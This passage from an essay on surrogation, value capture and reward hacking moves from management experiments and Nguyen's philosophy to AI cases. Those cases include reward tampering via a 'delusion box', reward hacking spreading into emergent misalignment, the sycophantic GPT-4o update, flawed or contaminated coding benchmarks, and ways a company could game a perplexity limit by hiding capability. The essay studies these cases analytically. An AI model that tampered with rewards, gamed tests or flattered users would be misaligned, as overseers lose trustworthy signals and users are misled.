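A later experiment has the same difficulty. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online workers to imagine running a city's water treatment plant. A consultant had proposed nine ways to save money by changing the chemicals. All nine met the official standard, but they might make the water worse, which could seriously affect the very young, the very old and the ill. Half the participants received a fixed $5, and the rest received a bonus of 20 percent of the plant's savings. The options were numbered from 1 to 9, with higher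 numbers meaning more surrogation. Participants with fixed pay chose 4.56 on average and those with the bonus chose 6.98, a large difference of about one standard deviation.

A participant could have known that the water would be worse and still chosen the bigger saving to get the bigger bonus. Akinyele allows for this, writing that managers may surrogate consciously or subconsciously. If surrogation means only acting as though the measure were the goal, both Ann and Beth do it. A participant's choice of water treatment doesn't show whether they are more like Ann or Beth.

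Akinyele also expected more surrogation under a rigid city council than under a flexible one, but found no significant difference. With 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Another problem is that participants with the rigid council read that it wanted to save as much as possible within the legal standard, whatever the consultant warned. Someone who then chose the largest saving was arguably doing what the council wanted, like Carl at the hotel.

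### Does thinking harder help?

In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) tested whether involving managers in choosing a strategy would reduce surrogation. Letting them make the choice reduced it but, to the researchers' surprise, having them deliberate about the strategy did not. This suggests that surrogation isn't simply a matter of forgetting the strategy. Choi and colleagues concluded that taking part in the actual choice seems both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. "Necessary" is too strong as a general claim, since their own earlier experiments had reduced it by paying on several measures.

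The result suggests that surrogation depends partly on commitment. A manager who has weighed up a strategy presumably understands it, but one who has chosen it may also feel that it is hers and try harder to make it work. Beth might therefore know, if asked, that a survey score isn't the same as a happy guest, but not care enough about the difference to think of it at the reception desk.

Other evidence suggests that thinking more may reduce surrogation. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, researchers scanned people's brains while they read phrases naming either measures or strategies. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active when people read about measures, which fits the idea that a measure is easier to think about than the aim behind it. People who showed more brain activity and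 took longer to respond also surrogated less. This doesn't establish that slowing people down would help, because people who already care about a strategy may take longer over their decisions.

Having to explain a decision may do more than deliberating in private, since a support technician who has to write down what she did for a customer can hardly avoid thinking about the customer. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes an experiment by Jeremiah Bentley on "narrative reporting", in which people explain their choices in words. The article separates distorted work, as when technicians close as many support requests as they can instead of fixing the faults, from the belief that the number of closed requests is "reality". The other experiments tend to combine these two problems. Written explanations can reduce the distortion, and Strategic Finance recommends them as a guard against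 the belief too.

Breda Sweeney and Patricia Martyn of the University of Galway studied workplaces with a colleague. Their FM magazine article, *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics*, describes two sites that make medical devices. At one, meetings began with the company's mission, and staff watched videos of patients who had received its products. One manager explained a product failure by saying the patient could be your mother, father or brother. Managers there interpreted their targets for quality, service and cost by asking what each meant for patients.

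Managers at the other site felt little connection to the company's official values. Local leaders talked instead about keeping the factory open and preserving jobs for the next generation. This also gave their staff something to care about beyond the figures, but it wasn't the purpose a defect rate is meant to serve. A manager who wants above all to protect jobs may have a reason to make the defect rate look better than it is, although the article reports that this concern led managers to put regulatory compliance first, even at extra cost. The study describes how managers talk about their measures, but it covers two sites and doesn't count how often anyone gamed a target, so it can't show whether the talk prevents gaming.

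### When the values are one's own

Surrogation concerns somebody else's strategy, whereas value capture, as Nguyen describes it, concerns a person's own values, so it might leave no original target behind. Value capture usually happens gradually. Nguyen told Science Friday about a "drift" in his own values. When he started dieting, climbing and doing philosophy, he could mostly ignore the scores that came with them and focus on interesting questions or on feeling better in his body. Over time he came to care about the scores themselves.

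His best-documented example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings published by *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, students had to find out what each school aimed to do. Some schools trained corporate lawyers, and others served poor communities nearby. Choosing between them made students think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After the rankings appeared, most students tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could, which they took to be the best.

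Nguyen distinguishes the schools from the students. A school that dropped in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so its administrators had to pursue the rankings even if their values hadn't changed. They were in Ann's position, and so were some students, because employers also look at rankings. But Espeland and Sauder found that a majority of students seemed to value the rankings in themselves.

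Money matters less in another of his examples. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life in its Human Development Index, and its committee issued the ranking with a long report warning that it was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became determined to climb the ranking, although a higher place brought no concrete reward. It may have brought prestige, so the example doesn't completely rule out self-interest. But it shows that a warning attached to a number may do little to stop people from adopting it as a goal.

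### Why capture might be harmful, and why it might not

Nguyen bases his case against capture on how people learn what to value. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he argues that they try out a goal, live with it, and adjust it if it leaves them bored or miserable. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of moving up a scale of difficulty, and came to dread his climbing days. He then looked for elegant climbs that he could do delicately and with control, and was happy.

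Institutions need measures that strangers can apply in the same way everywhere, so they prefer ones that ignore local detail. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say how large it should be. A distant official could administer acres much more easily, but ten acres might feed one family well and leave another hungry. A person who adopts an institution's metric unchanged is in a similar position to the hungry family, because the metric suits the institution and she can't alter it. Fitbit, for example, decides how its device counts steps, and the user can't change that.

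This argument shows that adopted metrics are likely to fit badly, but some will fit well by luck. Nguyen grants that some climbers flourish when they adopt the difficulty scale as their goal, and that a clear shared target can be worth its drawbacks when millions of people have to cooperate, as in a vaccination campaign.

One objection is that people often choose their metrics knowingly. The game designer Jane McGonigal argues that points and levels can make dull tasks fun, and someone who buys a step counter because she is lazy may want the step count to become her goal. Nguyen answers that consenting to a value doesn't make it fit the person who adopts it. He compares this to accepting the licence terms on a new phone, which the buyer can accept or refuse as a whole but can't change. He is right that consent and fit are different, but a lazy person may do better with a badly fitting goal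 that gets her out of the house than with a perfect one that doesn't. If she checks now and then that the counter is helping, she is using it as a proxy, which Nguyen doesn't object to.

Ridge's *The Value of Value Capture* (2021) describes a case where checking is itself dangerous. He imagines someone at high risk of alcoholism, for whom an occasional glass of wine would be ideal. The risk from any one glass is tiny, so she has a good reason to drink on each occasion, but if she always acts on it she may ruin her life. Ridge treats her at each moment as a separate player in a game against her other selves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each glass gives her 1 unit of pleasure now and causes her later selves 2 units of expected harm. Each evening's self gains by drinking, but 100 glasses bring her 100 units of pleasure and 200 units of expected harm.

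A woman trying to stay sober might do better to believe that a single drink would make her an alcoholic. The belief is false, but she is less likely to argue herself out of it at the bar. The app Nomo could strengthen the belief by counting her sober time to the minute and awarding chips at milestones. Ridge concludes that Nguyen conflates two ways values can be wrong. They can be false, or holding them can make a person's life worse, and this woman's simplified values are wrong only in being false.

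His reply is convincing about the moment of temptation. But he judges the app by whether her life goes better, which is a different target from the count of sober days. Suppose her count reaches a year, but she has replaced the wine with sleeping pills. She has gamed the count, and if the count is now all she cares about, she won't notice. She could protect herself by refusing to reconsider the rule in a bar and instead reviewing it once a year with her doctor.

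### How could a captured person find out?

According to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible episode about Nguyen's 2026 book of the same name, he was so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left philosophy after ten years. He then stopped chasing the profession's metrics and followed his curiosity. His boredom was a late and ambiguous warning. Boredom can be a sign that a philosopher is living badly, but he may still be writing excellent papers. To find out whether the journal rankings had misrepresented his work, Nguyen would have to compare his papers with what he had hoped to write.

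Some captured people never get even this signal. They aren't torn between two sets of values, because the simpler set has replaced the other. Nguyen stresses that such people can be energetic and wholehearted, like a businessman who lives for money.

Remembering an earlier aim can help someone notice that a measure has replaced it. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten that aim. People who never remembered would have no such story to tell, so these stories can't show how often people do remember. A student who adopted the law school rankings as her goal before working out what she wanted from a legal career has no earlier aim to recall, though she may have lost the chance to form one of her own.

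Capture usually affects one part of life, so people may still notice a problem because of what they value in other parts. A woman who walks to raise her step count may keep going until her knees hurt, and she still wants to climb the stairs without pain. She can tell from the pain that the walking has a downside, but not that it has stopped making her fitter, since a marathon runner can have sore knees too. She would have to check her fitness separately to learn whether she had been gaming the count.

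Outsiders can sometimes see what a person captured by a measure has stopped looking at. A relative of Nguyen went on a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily total. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but they may simply have preferred walking. To find out, his relative could have asked them before the trip whether they would give up the opera for their step counts, or afterwards whether they wished they had gone.

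If people who adopt a measure as their goal later regretted it, that would be good evidence that they had wanted something else all along, but a lack of regret would prove little. A man might take up running to lose weight and come to love racing. If a friend points out that he has stopped losing weight, he can agree, remember why he started, and carry on. He hasn't overlooked any gaming, because he knowingly changed his goal. A man who runs only to keep up a streak on his phone might give the same answer. The best available test is probably to ask each man to recall his old aim and how the new one replaced it, and see whether he still prefers the new one. Even then, years of watching the streak may have shaped the second man's answer.

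The academic in Nguyen's example of application capture is easier to help, because she still says she wants truth and understanding. A colleague can ask her which of her papers taught her the most and which has the most citations. If the answers differ, she can see the problem by her own standards.

An institution can lose its aim without any of its members changing their minds. Suppose a law school was founded to serve its town, and the teachers who remember this retire one by one. Their successors, hired after the rankings began, have only ever wanted the school to rank higher, so they have no earlier aim of their own to recall or regret losing. They could still learn about the original aim from the founding documents, or from townspeople who remember when the school gave free legal advice, but that wouldn't necessarily make them want it.

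## Can a machine-learning system game a reward that is formally its goal?

The newer teachers at the law school could still learn from its founding documents that it once had another aim. A program that learns by reinforcement has no such history, only a reward to earn. In the textbook version, it receives a reward r after each action, and the objective is to maximise the expected total

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

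where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula has no separate term for what the designers wanted. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, went further with his "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising a total of this kind.

If the reward hypothesis is true, some reward would express each goal. It doesn't follow that the reward a programmer actually wrote expresses the goal she had in mind. So although the hypothesis sounds similar, it differs from the claim that every goal is identical to its measurement.

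The boat-racing program that drove in circles collecting bonus items earned plenty of reward, so by the formula it did well. Researchers call this reward hacking because they judge the program by what its designers intended, which was for the boat to race, and the formula doesn't include that intention. Surprising behavior alone doesn't count as reward hacking. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, which had learned from a reward for winning, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move commentators at first took for a mistake. Nobody called that reward hacking, because its designers wanted it to win at Go.

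Formal accounts such as that of Skalse and colleagues capture that intention by adding a second term for the true goal. Majka and colleagues conclude that the true goal and the proxy can diverge when a system learns from data without accounting for cause and effect.

It is also unclear whose goal the reward is. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the models behind ChatGPT are trained. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. After training, the model can answer customers without being scored. The reward is therefore literally the goal of the training procedure, but that doesn't settle what the trained model pursues, if anything. Similarly, a farmer who breeds from the dogs with the best scores at sheepdog trials gets dogs that herd sheep well, but they don't necessarily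 care about scores.

### Tampering with the signal

When an agent plans by predicting the results of its actions, its behaviour depends heavily on what it uses those predictions to maximise. In 2011 the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving such an agent a "delusion box", a device that lets it change what its sensors report. They argued that an agent built to maximise reward would use the box to give itself the highest reward possible. Computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed avoiding this by having the agent apply a fixed utility function to its model of the world, instead of maximising a number it receives from outside.

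Suppose a robot has to tidy a three-room flat, and a camera counts the tidy rooms and sends the robot the total. The robot can tidy all three rooms, or it can tape a photograph of a tidy ten-room mansion over the lens. The first kind of agent, a *signal maximiser*, chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[signal | a].

It predicts a signal of 3 from tidying and 10 from the photograph, so it reaches for the tape. The second kind, an *outcome judge*, chooses the action with the highest value of

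E[U(outcome) | a],

where U is a fixed function that here counts tidy rooms. It predicts three tidy rooms from tidying and none from the photograph, so it tidies. It would also have a reason not to rewrite U to give every flat a score of 10. After the change it would leave the rooms in a mess, and its present function gives a messy flat 0.

The owner of the flat would say that the signal maximiser had cheated. Under the robot's own objective, this is not cheating, because a signal of 10 is better than a signal of 3 and the photograph is the easiest way to get a 10. For an outcome judge, however, tampering is a bad way to get rooms tidy.

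An agent that judges outcomes can still game what its owner wanted. If its utility function U counts a room as tidy when nothing is on the floor, the robot may throw the owner's clothes out of the window. It hasn't tampered with anything, and the result scores highly under U. Hibbard's proposal protects the link between the utility function and the world, but the designers still have to choose the right function.

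An operationalist can accept outcome judges. U could be defined as the count that an unobstructed camera would give. The photograph would then add nothing to U, and the definition wouldn't refer to any tidiness beyond what cameras detect. The outcome judge needs a target distinct from the incoming signal, much as the parents in Wentworth's account value their son's reading whether or not they are watching. But the comparison between the two agents doesn't show that this target must be non-operational.

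Today's language models don't fit neatly into either category. Training can make tampering more likely even in a model that never plans for reward, because it makes tricks that earn high ratings more common, whatever led the model to try them.

### Permission to cheat

A developer might train a model on programming tasks and reward any program that makes the tests report success. If the model finds a way to do this without solving the task, the training reinforces that trick. The effects can also spread when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". Evan Hubinger and his colleagues at Anthropic described this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025.

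One countermeasure, *inoculation prompting*, changes the training instructions but not the reward. Researchers tell the model during training that gaming the reward is allowed, or even ask it to do so, and then test it without that instruction. In these experiments, models that had misbehaved on request during training behaved better in later tests than models that had learned to misbehave without being asked.

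The trick earns the same reward whether or not the prompt permits it. The result is therefore a problem for the view that reward alone determines what a model learns from an episode. It is still consistent with the formalism, which treats the prompt as part of the situation the model responds to. A model can learn to behave differently depending on whether the prompt permits the trick.

Permission to use the trick redefines the goal of the single task, but not the developers' goal. Once the prompt asks the model to pass the tests by any means, using the trick is following the instructions, much as bluffing is part of playing poker. But the developers still want software that works, and they would be dismayed if the model used the trick on a customer who hadn't permitted it. They have changed what they ask for in training, but they still judge the experiment by how the model behaves afterwards.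 In Texarkana, by contrast, the contractors wanted the schools to keep judging the programme by the test score even after everyone knew how the pupils had got it.

The reason permission helps is less certain. Rewarding a trick nobody requested may strengthen a general tendency to disregard what people want, while rewarding a requested one may strengthen a tendency to follow instructions. Or the model may have learned to misbehave only when a prompt resembles those used in training, so ordinary tests miss the problem. Maxime Riché and a co-author argued in February 2026 that an effect of this kind confounds the experiments. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common countermeasures can hide misalignment, which then appears only when something in the context triggers it. If this is true of a particular model, its good behaviour in tests is a proxy that has improved more than the behaviour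 it is meant to measure.

### What the testers felt

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so their ratings can favor sycophancy.

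New weights can reverse which answer scores higher, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid answer gets 7 from the main signal and 5 from the users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 4 and 9. On the main signal alone, the candid answer scores higher, 7 to 4. If both signals count equally, the flattering answer has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. Anyone who thinks the reward is the goal has to say that the new weights gave OpenAI a new goal, which flattery served better. OpenAI instead writes about the difficulty of defining "the correct set of reward signals", and a set of signals can be correct only by some standard other than the total it produces.

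OpenAI's measurements before the launch showed little sign of a problem. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of questions and tasks. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the existing model. These users seemed to like it. But some experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went by the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

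The testers did not clearly catch the gaming. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI also doesn't report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about every third update, their unease would be weak evidence that any particular update was flawed.

The testers' unease carries more weight because OpenAI had already said what it wanted. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the testers knew the document well. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, describes the goal for ChatGPT as helping users "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". A model that praises every plan is little help with decisions, however many thumbs-up it receives. The standard in this case was therefore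 partly the judgement of experienced people and partly a stated intention.

OpenAI responded with more measurement by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. An operationalist could argue that these tests, had they existed in April, might have caught the problem without relying on anyone's feelings. But OpenAI wanted the tests because it already objected to sycophancy. It also promised to block future launches on the basis of qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good, so it hasn't made the new tests the sole basis for launch decisions.

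### Correct code that fails

The identity claim looks more plausible for programming, because a program either passes a set of tests or doesn't. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a problem description, called an issue, and changes the project's code. One set of tests checks whether the change fixes the issue, and another checks that nothing else has broken. When OpenAI introduced the collection in 2024, it wrote that if the first set passes, "this means the edit solves the issue". Taken literally, that rules out correct solutions that fail and wrong ones that pass.

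OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that correct solutions often fail the benchmark. The company had at least six experienced software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems, or about 82, which is at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent, but its page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

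The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the issue didn't. In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of programs was ignoring type hints, notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a programmer who fixed the tool but gave the function another name would fail. In other problems, the tests checked for fixes the issue didn't describe. One issue described a single missing answer in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three issues, so models that fixed the one described still failed.

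Scores could also be too high, because the projects are public and their code often ends up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI compares training on such material to showing students the questions and solutions before an exam. This resembles Texarkana, except that a company can train its model on the answers without meaning to.

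The engineers couldn't have found the unfair tests by running them, because running a test shows only that a solution failed. They had to read the issue and judge whether a solution met its requirements. The standard was again a stated intention, interpreted by people who knew the subject. Replacing the tests with ones that accept any name for the function would solve the problem, as an operationalist could point out, but whoever writes the new tests has to decide that the name doesn't matter, and they can't learn that from the old tests.

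Replacing the whole benchmark didn't solve the problem either. The Decoder reported that OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew its endorsement after finding that roughly 30 percent of the tasks were flawed. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. An operationalist can deal with this copying by adding a rule. For example, when Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes everything in a project's history after the date of the issue.

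A solution can also pass fair tests and still be bad code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with the decisions of maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, which were written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR adjusted this figure for noise in the maintainers' decisions, so their judgement isn't a perfect standard either. It also warns against concluding that the agents couldn't have done better, since, unlike human programmers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

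The coding company Cognition has tried to turn the maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, asked whether a project's maintainer would merge a model's code into the project. For the harder second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing realistic problems and marking criteria. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores 0, and the others get a weighted total. Some criteria cover things the instructions don't mention, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring part of the code. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at the launch, scored 45.5 percent on this version, compared with 54.6 percent on the previous one.

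The standard here is a person's judgement, but the result is again a score that developers can try to raise. If they trained models to satisfy the criteria, a maintainer might still find high-scoring code unpleasant to work with. She could then say that the criteria did not capture what she meant by code worth merging.

Cognition treats maintainers' past decisions as fallible. In 80 percent of the tasks, its reference solution differs from the change made in the original project. One of its automated checks found a security hole in a project's own code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after human review. A maintainer's decision to merge is final, like a cricket scorer's ruling, but it can still be wrong by her own standards, since she presumably wanted the code to be secure.

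### A speed limit for AI

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using a single kind of measurement to help slow down the whole industry. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens its *loss* is

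L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better predictions make both figures lower.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to exceed a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Gaming such a limit would mean making a model look less capable than it is, so that a company could build stronger models without appearing to exceed it.

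Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but show how easily a company could game it. The company could build a model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single "zebra" in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues think that such an obvious trick would probably be noticed, and that auditors could look for subtler ones by reading the company's algorithms and data. Auditors could also give a model extra training to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

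Other cases are harder to classify. A company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or change how it divides text into tokens. Either change could affect perplexity, and the company could have good engineering reasons for it. Larsen and colleagues think it may be unclear what counts as "gaming" the definition. An auditor who knew only the rules for calculating perplexity could check whether the company had followed them, but she would need to know whether the model had become more capable to decide whether the company had evaded the limit.

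Differences in how models divide text into tokens already make their losses hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. The model that divides the passage into 130 tokens has a loss of 1.00 per token, while the one that divides it into 160 has a loss of 0.81. Dividing by the number of letters instead would remove the difference. People would prefer that calculation because they don't believe that splitting words into smaller pieces makes a model more intelligent.

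Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the objection with the most figures behind it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. The first is that loss reflects only pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, and misses what the model gains from later reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The comparison uses scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

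| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a similar pattern in models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as they did among the best models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doesn't assume the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

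Kaplan and Ivanov both check one measure against another, so an operationalist could accept their figures, but she would still have to explain why the capability index should take precedence over the loss. Someone who defined capability as predicting text could insist that GPT-4o and o3 were equally capable and that the index measures something else. Kaplan has an answer because he says the limit is meant to prevent AI systems from building ever better AI systems without human oversight. What finished models can do matters for that purpose, so he proposes also testing whether models can evade monitoring and measuring how much they speed up AI research. Although his evidence is another measure, he justifies choosing it by what he intends the limit to do.

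Pachocki hadn't claimed that the measurement and the goal were identical. According to Larsen and colleagues, he named progress outside pretraining as one of the weaknesses of his own proposal and asked for other measurements alongside perplexity. The two scientists disagree mainly about how much a limit on perplexity alone would achieve.

Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could make the figure worse at almost no cost, without weakening their models. The third is that limiting only pretraining would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A company that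 followed the limit in good faith might therefore rely more on the training in which a badly chosen reward can do the most harm.
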